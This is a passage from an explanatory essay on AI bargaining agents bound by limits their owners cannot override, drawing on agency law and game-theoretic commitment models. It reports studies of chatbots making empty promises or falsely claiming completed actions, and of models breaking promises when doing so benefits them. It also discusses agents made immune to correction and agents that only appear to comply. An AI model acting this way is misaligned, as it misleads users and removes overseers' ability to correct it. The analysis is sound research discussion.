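An agent might tell the counterpart that its owner cannot change its limit. But a language model usually has no independent way to check whether this is true. The owner may have written it in the model's instructions, but an owner who is bluffing can write the same thing.

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies an everyday version of this problem. A chatbot may promise to remind someone of something tomorrow, even though it will not run again until that person writes to it. The paper calls this an empty commitment because nothing in the agent's tools or the system running it can carry out the promised action. Whether a promise is empty depends on how the agent is set up, not on whether it later changes its mind.

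The researchers gave four open-weight models 293 requests for later action, such as setting reminders, watching for an event, arranging a callback or remembering a fact for next time. The models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The requests ran in five setups. One had no tools, another had basic tools such as a clock and a calculator, and the other three added a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass work to human staff. Each model played both a general assistant and a customer-support agent, and in half of the trials it also received a short statement of what it could do after the conversation ended. The trials produced 23,440 responses.

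With no tools and no statement, the general assistant failed in 45.9% of its responses. It promised something it could not do in 37.2% and falsely claimed to have already done something in 8.7%. Another model judged the responses using fixed rules, and a comparison with 400 human labels showed it flagged too many failures. Even if every disputed case counts as a success, the failure rate is still at least 31.5%.

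Telling the models the truth about their setup reduced failures from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools. It made no difference when they had a scheduler, partly because the remaining problem was that some models promised a reminder they could have set and then didn't set it.

GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed only 4.4% of the time with no tools and no statement, though it also judged its own responses. It mostly avoided empty promises by saying that it could not do what the user asked. A similarly careful bargaining agent might say that it does not know whether its owner can intervene. That would be honest, but it would not help the owner prove a commitment.

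An agent may break a promise that it could keep. Tang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shi and colleagues, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, which found that leading models broke public promises in strategic settings when they benefited from doing so. This is a reason to enforce promises from outside the model, as researchers have done when testing whether contracts that agents negotiate themselves help them cooperate. Ciliberto and colleagues go further by proving that an agent cannot break its contract, but they have not yet measured whether agents can find the required proofs in time and finish useful work with acceptable overhead. None of this work tests whether a counterpart would give way to an agent bound by such a contract.

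### The law as a hidden override

An owner who has thrown away every password may still have a legal right to take back control. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, a principal can revoke an agent's authority "notwithstanding any agreement" between them, so a contract that calls the authority irrevocable does not normally make it so. The revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it.

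The main exception is a power given as security, which exists to protect the holder or a third person rather than to serve the owner. A typical example is a lender's power to sell property that a borrower has pledged. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the borrower cannot revoke the power, which lasts until the borrower has met the obligation it secures. The Restatement also recognises irrevocable proxies for voting shares, where legislation allows them.

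English law is similar. Mondaq's *The law of agency* sets out Lord Sumption's two conditions for irrevocable authority from the UK Supreme Court's 2016 *Angove's* judgment. The parties must agree that the authority is irrevocable, and it must secure the agent's own interest, either in property or in a debt that the principal owes the agent personally. The judgment, published by The National Archives, traces the security requirement to older cases, including one from 1848. Louisiana's rule looks somewhat broader. *Termination by principal*, an article of the state's Civil Code published by the Louisiana State Legislature, lets the parties make an agent's authority irrevocable if the arrangement also serves the interest of the agent or a third person.

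A company that only earns a fee for holding out on price would probably not qualify under the American or English rule. To bind herself through such a company, an owner might have to give it a stake of its own, for example by borrowing the purchase money from it and giving it authority over the purchase as security.

The rules on revocation apply to people and organisations, such as a custodian or supplier. According to Kleinberger (2011), a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, even when it acts as an intermediary. The rules therefore apply to software only by analogy. An owner who can switch a program off doesn't need a legal right to revoke its authority.

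Other rules help the counterpart hold the owner to a deal the agent has made. If the owner secretly revokes a human agent's authority, the agent may keep "apparent authority". The American Law Institute says this lasts as long as the counterpart can reasonably believe that the agent still has permission to act.

The law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which covers contracts made by software. Under the Massachusetts version, published by the state's General Court as *Automated transactions; contracts*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. A party therefore can't back out just because no human took part in the negotiation.

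The United Nations trade-law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), takes the same approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in 2024 as a template for national legislation. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the model law attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to take them, even if the outcome was unexpected. According to the accompanying guide, controlling the system's operation, deploying it and benefiting from what it does can all help to identify this person. An owner who has given up control would presumably still count as the user, because she deployed the agent and stands to gain from its deals. She could dispute this slightly more easily if her supplier had set the agent's limits.

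An optional article in UNCITRAL's text does let her out of some surprising deals. The counterpart cannot rely on an action by her agent if she could not reasonably have expected it and he knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. If her agent sold a $20,000 house for $20, a buyer who understood that something had gone wrong could not hold her to the sale. The parties can agree to exclude this article, so a worried counterpart can ask her for this in advance.

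Legal rules of this kind mostly govern whether an owner can escape a deal, not whether she can accept one that her agent has refused. Giving the agent irrevocable power does not by itself remove the owner's power to contract in person, so the counterpart still has a reason to call her.

### Evidence about the right doubt

Proof that covers only some of these points may not change the counterpart's behaviour at all. Xie (2026) shows this in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, using a model in which a seller and a buyer each give an agent a fixed rule. The seller's rule leaves the buyer a set share of what the seller's agent thinks the item is worth. The buyer's rule requires a set share of what the buyer's agent thinks it is worth.

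Suppose both shares are 20%, and the seller's agent values the item at $110 while the buyer's agent values it at $100. The seller's agent will ask for $88, but the buyer's agent will pay no more than $80, so they fail to trade even though both follow the same rule. A certificate that the seller's agent followed its rule would not help, because they disagree about the item's value. Evidence of what the seller's agent knew when it valued the item at $110 might help. If the buyer instead suspected the seller's agent of ignoring its rule, the certificate would be the right evidence.

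When evidence does address the doubt, both sides can demand less. In one of Xie's numerical examples, a buyer who cannot verify the seller's rule demands at least 25% of the item's value, and the seller remains free to charge high prices. With verification, the seller sticks to a restrained price and the buyer accepts a minimum of 5%. For an item worth either 1 or 3, the seller's expected payoff rises from 0.854 to 1.099 before the cost of verification. Xie chose the numbers to produce this result, so the example shows only that it can happen. The model also assumes that owners cannot freely override their agents once the agents have received their private information, but a counterpart facing a supposedly uninterruptible agent would doubt exactly that.

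Several small doubts can add up to a large one. Suppose a counterpart is 90% sure that the right program is running, 90% sure that it will hold firm, and 90% sure that nobody has an override. If these doubts are independent, he is 73% sure of all three, which leaves up to a 27% chance that a low offer would succeed. That is below the 50% threshold in the L/R game, so he would still give way, but above the 20% threshold with Koçkesen and Ok's payoffs, so he would try the low offer. To deter him with those payoffs, the owner would need to make him about 93% sure of each point.

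The other side may not want to be convinced. Leskelä expects that AI systems will find it easier to verify cooperative promises than threats, because checking usually takes effort from both sides and the target of a threat has little reason to help. She makes an exception for devices simple enough to understand without that effort. A house seller could decline to examine the attestation of a buyer's agent, hoping that the buyer would see no point in binding himself to a limit the seller would never check. But if the buyer has already bound himself, the agent will refuse $17,000 whether or not the seller has looked.

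## What happens when both sides send agents that cannot yield?

If the two agents' limits leave no price that both can accept, there is no deal, however much their owners would have gained from one. In one influential model, both owners commit their agents even though they can foresee this danger, and the talks fail more often the more reliable the commitments are. Other models predict a delay, or even an immediate agreement. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about how a commitment can give way.

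### Crossing letters

Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. When two people there bargain face to face, whoever first attaches the words to an offer wins.

Schelling then considered bargaining by letter. An offer binds its author when signed, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. Suppose the house buyer signs a letter offering $16,000 at most, and before it arrives the seller, who would have accepted $12,000, signs one demanding at least $19,000. Either letter would have succeeded alone, but both parties are already bound when they read the other's, so they lose a sale worth $8,000 to them combined.

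A careful bargainer will therefore ask whether the other side has committed before she commits herself. Schelling noticed that this caution favours anyone known to be unreachable. News of the seller's commitment cannot deter a buyer who receives no messages, so the seller knows that she must hold back to prevent a stalemate.

Governments have stumbled into wars in a similar way. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) gives the example of the Ohio River Valley in the 1750s, where Britain and France sent expeditions and built forts to claim disputed land. Neither government wanted a war, but decisions by people on the spot led their forces to clash, and neither side then felt able to back down.

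### Why both sides would take the risk

The letters show how breakdown can happen, but not whether sensible bargainers would risk it. Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen published a model of that decision in 2008. *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (Miettinen 2022), a chapter in a collection edited by Karagözoğlu and Hyndman (2022), explains the model's logic.

Two sides divide a surplus of 1. Before they talk, each can pay a small cost *c* to try to bind itself to reject anything below a share it chooses. Each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, regardless of the share demanded and the outcome of the other side's attempt. If only one attempt succeeds, the other side takes whatever is left. If both succeed and the demands add up to more than 1, there is no deal and both get nothing. If neither succeeds, they bargain as usual. The model allows any efficient division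 in that case, and the figures below assume an equal one.

Moderate commitments can be ruled out first. A side that binds itself to accept no less than half never does better than one that stays flexible, so it pays *c* for nothing. Once neither side would bind itself to half or less, demanding 70% has no advantage over demanding everything, because it would avoid a clash only with an opponent bound to 30% or less. The only sensible choices left for each side are to stay flexible or to try for the whole surplus.

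If attempts hold 90% of the time, a side can expect the following shares, before subtracting the small cost of trying.

| | Other side tries | Other side stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| This side tries | 0.095 | 0.95 |
| This side stays flexible | 0.05 | 0.5 |

When both sides try to commit, both attempts hold 81% of the time and nobody gets anything. Each side has a 9% chance that only its own attempt holds, which wins it everything, and a 1% chance that neither holds, which gives it half. Its expected share is therefore 0.09 + 0.005 = 0.095, or in general *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)²/2 = (1 − *q*²)/2. A side that stays flexible against an opponent who tries gets half only if the opponent's attempt fails, so its expected share is (1 − *q*)/2, or 0.05.

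Trying is therefore better whatever the other side does. Both sides try, and each expects 0.095 of the surplus when each could have had 0.5. In the house sale, where the surplus is $8,000, each expects $760 instead of $4,000.

Staying flexible is so unattractive because a bargainer has nothing to lose by clashing with an opponent who has successfully claimed everything. Miettinen traces this idea to the economist Frederik Zeuthen, who wrote in 1930 about bargainers weighing a conflict against a concession. The more aggressive the opponent's position, the less a bargainer gains by avoiding conflict. Zeuthen expected the two sides to meet in the middle, but here the small cost of committing has already eliminated the middle positions.

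### Better commitments, fewer deals

When both sides try, breakdown occurs with probability *q*², so it becomes more frequent as commitments become more reliable.

| Chance that an attempt holds | Chance of breakdown | Each side's expected share | Highest cost at which both still try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 70% | 49% | 0.255 | 0.105 |
| 90% | 81% | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| 99% | 98% | 0.010 | 0.005 |

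Each owner still has a reason to make her device more reliable. If both sides' attempts to commit succeed 90% of the time and one owner raises her rate to 99%, her expected share increases from 0.095 to 0.0995, while her opponent's falls from 0.095 to 0.0095. He loses about 19 times as much as she gains.

The last column of the table comes from comparing a side's two choices when its opponent tries to commit. Trying adds *q*(1 − *q*)/2 to the side's expected share, so it is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. At somewhat higher costs, as Baliga and Sjöström explain, the game becomes chicken, in which each side wants to commit if and only if the other stays flexible. With 99% reliability, a cost of just over 0.5% of the surplus is enough.

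Agreement also becomes possible again if attempts to commit never fail, but only if both sides expect the same one to give way. Ellingsen and Miettinen found three possible outcomes in this case. In two of them, one side commits and takes everything while the other stays flexible. In the third, each side leaves to chance whether it commits, and conflict is likely. If two flexible sides would split the surplus equally and committing costs 1% of it, each side would try to commit 98% of the time and they would clash 96% of the time.

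The model's prediction is less firm for a side that already expects a large share. If ordinary bargaining would give it a share *y*, trying to commit against an opponent who also tries adds only *q*(1 − *q*)(1 − *y*) to its expected share. At 90% reliability, this is 0.045 for a side expecting half and 0.018 for one expecting 80%. A side that expects everything has no reason to commit. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, put people in this strong position in an experiment, and they often committed anyway, usually to an even split, with almost no breakdowns in later rounds. But commitments never failed in the experiment, so it doesn't test the *q*² result.

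Making breakdown more painful may not help either. Baliga and Sjöström study a version in which two countries each hold half of a territory and each knows only its own cost of attempting a commitment. Suppose these costs are equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and half the territory's value, attempted commitments hold 90% of the time, and each country is equally likely to win a war. The chance of war is about 2% if war costs each country 10% of the territory's value, and about 15% if it costs each 40%. A country will give up more to avoid a worse war, which makes attempting a commitment against it more rewarding.

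### When backing down has a price

Ellingsen and Miettinen built on an earlier model by Vincent Crawford (1982), in which a bargainer can always back down but may find the penalty too high. Each side announces a demand without penalty, and only then learns privately how large the penalty for backing down would be. A union leader who promises a pay rise, for example, cannot be sure how angry the members will be if the union settles for less.

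Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, analyzes a simple version in which backing down costs either nothing or, with probability *q*, more than the whole surplus. Breakdown with probability *q*² is possible at any value of *q*, but it is unavoidable only when *q* is below one half. When *q* is 90%, Ellingsen and Miettinen predict that both sides will try for everything, but in Dutta's model they could also settle on half each.

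A free demand for half can deter a greedier one, because it may turn out to be binding. In a variant in Dutta's paper, both sides' costs of backing down become public after the demands. Suppose one side has asked for half, and the other considers asking for almost everything. The greedy side gets what it asks for only if its own cost turns out to be high and the other side's doesn't, which has probability *q*(1 − *q*). If its own cost is zero, it can back down and accept half. If both costs are high, it gets nothing. Its expected share is therefore about (1 − *q*)(*q* + ½). That is 0.56 when *q* is 30%, which is better than half, but only 0.14 when *q* is 90%. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, neither side would accept even a small cost to bind itself to half, so neither has this protection.

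Their result also assumes that an attempt to commit is equally likely to hold whatever the other side demands. Dutta questions this. If the cost of backing down can take any value in a range, and both sides learn it almost exactly before deciding whether to retreat, then a greedier demand leaves the opponent less to gain by retreating and so makes the opponent more likely to stand firm. It then no longer makes sense for either side to demand the whole surplus. Breakdown disappears if both sides face the same uncertain cost, or if their costs are independent and high costs are common enough.

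Dutta uses Anna Hazare's campaign for an anti-corruption law in India to show how the losses from backing down can become visible. Hazare and the government made incompatible demands before either could know whom the public would support. Rallies and opinion polls then showed enormous support for Hazare, so retreating would have lost him credibility with a great many people. The government had less to lose and eventually backed down.

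### How a moderate demand weakens the other side

The advantage of moderation is easiest to see when the loss from backing down is known and grows with the size of the concession. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, gives a one-round model of this kind. Suppose each side loses 1 for every 1 it concedes, and side A demands 0.8 of the surplus. If side B responds by demanding 0.5, the demands exceed the surplus by 0.3.

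If B accepted A's terms, it would get 0.2 but lose 0.3 by retreating, so B prefers no deal. If A accepted B's terms, it would get 0.5 and lose 0.3, leaving 0.2, so A gives way. A's large demand makes B's refusal believable. If A had asked for 0.6 instead, B would still have gained by backing down, and its refusal would no longer have been believable.

In this example, neither side can end up with more than two thirds of the surplus. Raising each side's cost of retreating to 9 for every 1 conceded narrows the possible shares to between about 47% and 53%. As the costs rise further, the possible shares narrow towards a single division, which favours the side with the higher cost. If retreating always costs A twice as much as it costs B, A's share approaches two thirds.

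Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, extends this to bargainers who can make new demands after a failed round. They agree immediately if their strategies are renegotiation-proof, which roughly means that they never stick with a plan when another workable plan would be better for both. Dutta thinks of such bargainers as people who know each other well. Without this condition, agreement can be delayed. For example, both sides may start with extreme demands and soften them over time.

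All this is encouraging for owners of agents that can be overruled only at a penalty. It applies less to agents that nobody can overrule, because Dutta's bargainers can always retreat if they accept the penalty. Without that option, they would be playing the Nash demand game, in which two sides name their shares at the same time and get nothing if the shares add up to more than the whole. Baliga and Sjöström point out that this game has many equilibria, and both sides demanding everything can be one of them. Dutta's model leads to a single division as the penalty for retreating grows very large, but two owners who have made retreat impossible have no guarantee of reaching that division.

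### Waiting for the other side to give in

A bargainer may also be unsure whether the other side is committed at all. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models this situation. A few bargainers are obstinate, meaning that they always demand a particular share, accept anything at least as good, and refuse everything else. The rest are flexible but can imitate the obstinate ones. After the opening demands, each flexible bargainer keeps up the pretence and hopes the other will drop it first.

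Suppose each side demands 60%, the deal loses 1% of its value each day, and 5% of bargainers on each side are obstinate. In equilibrium, each side concedes at a rate of 2% a day, which leaves the other indifferent between waiting and conceding. Deals that happen take about 25 days on average. After about 150 days, every flexible bargainer would have conceded, so two sides still holding out must both be obstinate and will never agree. A flexible bargainer expects to get 40% of the initial surplus, the same as from conceding on the first day. Two flexible bargainers together lose a fifth of the surplus to waiting.

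Here too, a moderate demand makes a bargainer stronger. If one side asks for 50% while the second still asks for 60%, the second gives in immediately about 45% of the time. The side asking for less concedes at a faster rate, so its continued refusal convinces the other side sooner that it is obstinate. If only one bargainer in a thousand is obstinate, the immediate concession happens about 75% of the time. Abreu and Gul prove that delay and waste disappear as obstinate bargainers become vanishingly rare.

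Nobody in their model chooses to be obstinate, however. Owners who can buy uninterruptible agents do have that choice, and if many of them choose obstinacy, it will stop being rare. Proof that an agent cannot yield would end the waiting, because a flexible counterpart would have no reason to hold out. But if both sides had such proof, they would only learn sooner that they have no deal.

A commitment that eventually expires causes delay even when everyone can see it. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models bargaining in which each side's commitment lasts for an uncertain time. The two sides begin with incompatible offers and agree once one side's commitment has lapsed. Because they can keep bargaining, they lose time rather than the whole deal. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse faster.

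When more than two parties negotiate, the risk of delay depends on whether everyone has to agree. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, find that under a unanimity rule there is always an equilibrium in which everyone makes extreme commitments and agreement comes late. The problem gets worse as the number of parties grows. If a proposal can pass with even one party opposed, the delay disappears, because the proposer will leave out the party demanding the most. A firm that needs parts from all five of its suppliers therefore risks this delay, while a firm that needs any four of them does not.

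### Which model fits software agents?

Economists wrote these models about people, firms and governments. Which model applies to software depends mostly on what could stop an agent's limit from holding.

A price cap enforced outside the agent's neural network fits Ellingsen and Miettinen's assumptions well. It costs little to set up, and it blocks a payment of $16,001 as firmly as one of $19,000. It might still fail because of a software fault or a forgotten password, but the chance of failure doesn't depend on how much the other side demands. Owners therefore lack the incentive to moderate their demands that they have in Dutta's models, where a greedy demand makes the opposing agent firmer. If both owners use caps like this, and can see before the talks whether each cap has held, we should expect talks to break down often.

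Agents are closer to Dutta's models when their owners can overrule them but lose something by doing so. A purchasing manager who has to explain herself to a committee before raising her agent's limit will raise it if the deal is good enough. The other side can make this more likely by asking for less. If the other side doesn't know whether she can raise the limit, the situation is more like Abreu and Gul's, and both sides may wait to see who gives in.

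Because software can be copied, both owners might use the same product, and its limits might fail for the same reasons on both sides. When both sides try to commit, a side gains from trying only if its own commitment holds and the other's fails. That never happens if the two always hold or fail together. At 90% reliability, a side then expects 0.05 whether it tries or stays flexible, so even a tiny cost of trying makes staying flexible better. Each side would still gain by committing against a flexible opponent, so the result is a game of chicken rather than a return to the even split. If both sides do try to commit, they break down 90% of the time, compared with 81% when their commitments fail independently.

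Software can also record exactly when an owner set a limit and show it to the other side at once, which would prevent many cases where both sides commit before learning of the other's commitment. Miettinen describes two papers, by Duozhe Li (2011) and by Chung and Wood (2019), in which one side sees the other's attempt to commit before deciding whether to make its own. The side that moves first then asks for less than everything, leaving the second side just enough that a clash isn't worth the risk, and bargaining doesn't break down.

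If both sides' attempts would hold with probability *q*, the second side will stay flexible as long as the first side's terms leave it more than (1 − *q*)/2*q* of the surplus. This is about 5.6% at 90% reliability, or roughly $450 in the house sale, and about 0.5% at 99%. The more reliable the devices are, the less the first side has to leave, which gives each owner a strong reason to try to be first.

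This result requires the second side to see the exact limit. Miettinen notes that the original inefficiency returns if the second side sees the limit with some error and could mistake any demand for any other. A cap in published code that the second side can check would meet this requirement, but a neural network's tendency to hold firm would not.

Both owners would be better off if they could agree beforehand not to commit. Baliga and Sjöström assume that they cannot, reasoning that grabbing an advantage is already part of the bargaining. Schelling thought that parties who both feared a stalemate might agree to negotiate in secret, since neither can stake its reputation on a position that no outsider knows about. Secrecy would not remove a spending cap written in code. An online marketplace could instead require every agent on it to remain open to new instructions, although it would have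 to detect agents that only appeared to comply.

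## Why might each side hurry to commit first?

A side gains by committing first when the other side will see that binding limit before choosing its own. Schelling suggested, not very seriously, that right of way might go to the first driver who is visibly insured against every loss. That driver has no reason to avoid a crash, so others must yield, and no company will then insure a second driver similarly. If every driver knew this, they would all hurry to buy insurance.

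Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that this hurry is dangerous because it leads bargainers to bind themselves before they know enough. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work), and he called his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held". A year later he added that he thought this was among the most important problems to think about. The basic argument also applies to much simpler bargainers.

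### From giving way to racing

Kokotajlo uses "consequentialist" more narrowly than philosophers usually do, to mean a bargainer who chooses purely by the expected consequences of each action and ignores how the available options came about. Suppose a house seller of this kind would accept $12,000, and the buyer has irrevocably bound himself to pay no more than $12,500. Even if she knows he did it to squeeze her, she sells at $12,500, because she gains $500 by selling and nothing by refusing.

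Anyone who can predict this benefits from committing before the seller decides. Kokotajlo says consequentialists are both bullies and cowards, because they threaten people they expect to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. If the buyer is a consequentialist too, the seller could bind herself to $19,500 and leave him with the $500. Each therefore wants to commit before learning that the other has, which creates a commitment race.

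The race to commit also discourages thinking and learning. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer. He thinks there is a 75% chance that the seller would accept $12,000, and a 25% chance that another bid has raised her minimum to $15,000. If he waits a week, he can learn her minimum and then commit to paying at most $500 above it, for an average gain of $6,750. If he commits today, his best limit is $12,500, for an average gain of $5,625. But if she commits during the week, he gains only $500. He should therefore wait only if the chance that she does so is below 18%. Otherwise he will commit at once, with a 25% chance of losing a sale that both of them wanted.

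Such failures can also happen without greed. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each commit early on to punishing anyone who bullies them. Their definitions of bullying differ slightly, so when they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war.

The house sale can go wrong in the same way. If the buyer cannot raise more than $16,800, the seller can gain at most $4,800, while the buyer can gain up to $8,000. The Nash bargaining solution, a well-known definition of a fair deal, picks the price that maximizes the product of the two gains, which is $16,000. Another definition, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained, which makes the price $15,000. If the seller has bound herself to $16,000 and the buyer has bound himself to $15,000, they have no deal, even though both were trying to be fair.

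People rarely fight over such things today, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AGIs might. They could commit themselves just by altering their own code, others would find those commitments easier to believe, and some AGIs might be hard to retaliate against. The first two reasons are weaker for the agents firms use now, because an owner who can write a limit into an agent's code can usually remove it, and it is hard to prove that she can't.

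### Why it can pay not to know

In most decisions extra information does no harm, because a person can ignore it, but in bargaining it can, because the other side acts on what it expects that person to know. Schelling gives the example of a police officer who writes a car's licence number on a numbered, indelible ticket before speaking to the driver. Nothing the driver says can cancel the ticket, so he has no reason to make threats. A kidnapper likewise can't expect a ransom if he has no way to contact the family.

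Someone who is visibly out of reach before the other side commits to a threat may deter it, but Schelling points out that being out of town does no good when a messenger arrives with a threat that already binds its sender.

In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk who works on conflict between AI systems, explains how looking at the other side's commitment can leave you worse off. In his example, Alice registers her bargaining program, the procedure that will decide her demands, on a server that both sides trust. Bob can read it before choosing his own program, which would help him avoid a clash. But Alice has an incentive to add a rule that raises her demands if he reads it first, because someone who checks her demands probably intends to adapt to them. If she can't write such a rule, she can watch for his visit to the server and then lock in a high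 demand.

Suppose she will demand 90% of the surplus if Bob looks, leaving him 10%. If he binds himself to demanding half without looking, he gets half whenever her program allows it. On average he does better by not looking if the chance that her program allows it is above 20%, so he might accept almost an 80% risk of breakdown. DiGiovanni adds that the choice depends on Bob's attitude to risk and on how he expects to fare in a conflict.

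Secretly reading the program would not help Bob much, because if Alice assumes he has looked, she will demand the larger share anyway. He needs to convince her that he has not looked, which may be as hard as convincing her that he has no hidden override.

### What owners of bargaining agents could race over

To commit first, an owner has to give up control of her agent before the other side does. Launching the agent early is not enough, because an agent that still takes new instructions has not committed her to anything, even if it has quoted the same price for months. Owners who cut their testing short can give up control sooner, so they have an advantage, but they then know less about the other side and about how their agents behave.

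*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2026, describes a similar danger among powerful AIs. According to the agenda, they might commit themselves by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. This could help them cooperate, but it could also let several parties lock in incompatible demands.

An owner can also refuse to receive messages, which could give her the advantage Schelling saw in being known to be unreachable. Businesses already do this in a mild form. According to a passage from his later book, quoted in *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a firm that hires a debt-collection agency makes itself unavailable to hear the debtors' pleas or threats. An AI agent could do the same by accepting only prices and quantities from the other side, which would exclude even proof that the other side has committed.

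Once an owner has given up control, nothing she hears can change the agent's limit. Closing the channel therefore matters mainly while she is still choosing the limit, or if the agent adjusts to the messages it receives. The other side must also be able to see that the channel is closed. Otherwise, a supplier may expect his message to work and bind himself, leaving both sides unable to back down. If both sides close their channels, each is again committing without knowing whether the other already has.

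### A model with two phases

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) combines these moves in a model of two AI agents, again called Alice and Bob, who want the same resource. The model divides their interaction into the periods before and after time *T*, the first moment when each knows the single program the other has committed to.

Before *T*, each agent can do any of the following at a given moment:

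| Action | What it involves | Equivalent for an owner and her agent |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | Accept a verifiable constraint on one's future program, such as never taking less than 50% | Fix a price limit, or hand the decision to an agent she can't overrule |
| Open or close an information channel | Choose whether to learn of the other side's commitments, for example through a trusted server | Read a supplier's published limits, or block them |
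| Prepare | Think about strategy, or develop better ways to commit | Test the agent, or set up hardware that can prove what it is running |

After *T*, they bargain. Each credibly reports its demands and what it will do if the talks fail. They either agree on compatible demands and divide the resource, or lock in incompatible demands and do what they said they would, which might mean leaving the resource alone or fighting over it.

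An agent can make a partial commitment before *T*, binding itself to a general principle and leaving the details until it has learned more. The final program can also respond to the other side's program, so the first to commit does not automatically win.

In the model, Alice has a further reason to close a channel. Suppose she wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she is committed to it. Meanwhile, Bob might commit to a high demand, but only if he expects this to influence her. She tries to show him that it won't by closing the channel until her program is ready. A firm still setting up a verifiable price limit could announce that it will not read suppliers' terms until it has finished. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky, because Bob might close his channel for the same reason.

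Economists' models of bargaining usually assume a Nash equilibrium, which requires each side to expect the other's strategy correctly. DiGiovanni does not assume this, because each agent could choose from a vast range of programs and so will be unsure which one the other has chosen. Finding out could weaken an agent's position, because if it learns enough to make equilibrium a reasonable prediction, it may end up in an equilibrium that is worse for it.

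DiGiovanni argues that even capable agents may be unable to predict each other reliably from past behaviour. Bob's earlier decisions may have involved lower stakes and reflected beliefs about others that he has since revised, so Alice can't be sure what they imply now. DiGiovanni also doesn't expect all rational agents to predict each other by examining their own reasoning. He thinks it more realistic that they fall into clusters and accurately predict only agents in their own cluster.

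These are good reasons to doubt that two agents unfamiliar with each other will have correct expectations. Without that assumption, though, the model shows only which moves are available and why an agent might make them. Unlike Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, it cannot be used to predict how often talks will fail. It also assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. Only two agents interact at a time, so reputation plays no explicit part.

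### Would a capable agent reward an early commitment?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a race to commit first occurs only if somebody is foolish enough to reward the winner. He argues that a capable agent would respond in a way that leaves an early committer no better off than if it had asked for a fair share.

*Ultimatum Game*, an online reference article that discusses his ideas, illustrates this with two players dividing $10. One proposes a split, and if the other refuses it, both get nothing. Suppose the second player will accept only $9. The proposer might offer $9 half the time and $1 otherwise. The stubborn player then averages $4.50, less than the $5 it could have had by accepting an even split. If stubborn players can foresee this, they have no reason to bind themselves to $9.

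The second player needs to consider how proposers would respond before it binds itself. Otherwise, their response comes too late to deter it, and half the time both players get nothing. Kokotajlo replies that an agent that penalises a demand because of how it arose is not a consequentialist in his sense. He agrees that agents worth calling rational would probably handle such cases well, but he is not confident that the AGIs people build will be like that. He also suspects that there may be no simple, general decision rule that can cope with many different agents that learn about each other and bind themselves over time. He still expects AGIs to manage these conflicts better than humans do.

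In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni argues that the common advice to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness solves the problem only if one of two assumptions holds. One is that nearly all capable agents will settle on the same policy. They might not, because an agent learns what works from the counterparts it meets, and it may face high stakes before it is very capable.

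The other assumption is that the counterpart will choose a policy in response to one's own. DiGiovanni finds this hard to justify, because the advice is to avoid adapting to the counterpart for fear of exploitation, and the counterpart may reason the same way. Even if two firms use agents that run on the same model, and perhaps apply the same standard of fairness, the firms may set very different limits for those agents.

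A more elaborate reply is that an agent need not race if it always does what a wiser version of its earlier self would have committed to. Decision theorists call such an agent updateless. This could prevent commitments that an agent makes only because it overlooked something. But DiGiovanni points out that two updateless agents would both avoid acting on knowledge of the other's demands, since that knowledge weakens their bargaining position. They would then be in a game of chicken where neither responds to the other's choice, and each will hold firm if it expects the other to give in.

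DiGiovanni expects aggressive demands to be the exception, because a wider range of counterparts would accept a fair demand. He also thinks capable agents will probably avoid catastrophe, but he objects to treating this as guaranteed.

### A proposed solution and its flaw

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argued that nobody needs to hurry. If a commitment influences only those who learn of it before making their own, the main deadline for a party to commit is when it looks at what the other has done, and it can think for as long as it likes before then. The post is mostly about superintelligences that learn of each other's commitments by running simulations, so they can choose when to look. A house buyer can't choose when the seller's letter arrives, though he could leave it unopened.

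Two sides that commit without looking may still ask for too much, so the post proposes a graduated penalty. Suppose each side asks for 51% of a pie and allows the other 49%. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%. The second penalty discourages gambling. Without it, a side could ask for 70%, hoping the other wanted only 30%, and still keep 49% if it was wrong.

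Small overlaps therefore cause small losses, but the losses grow quickly. Under the same rule, two sides that each ask for 55% would each keep 35%, and two that each ask for 60% would each keep 20%. If both ask for two thirds, nothing is left. The post's argument depends on superintelligent bargainers guessing each other's demands well enough to avoid this.

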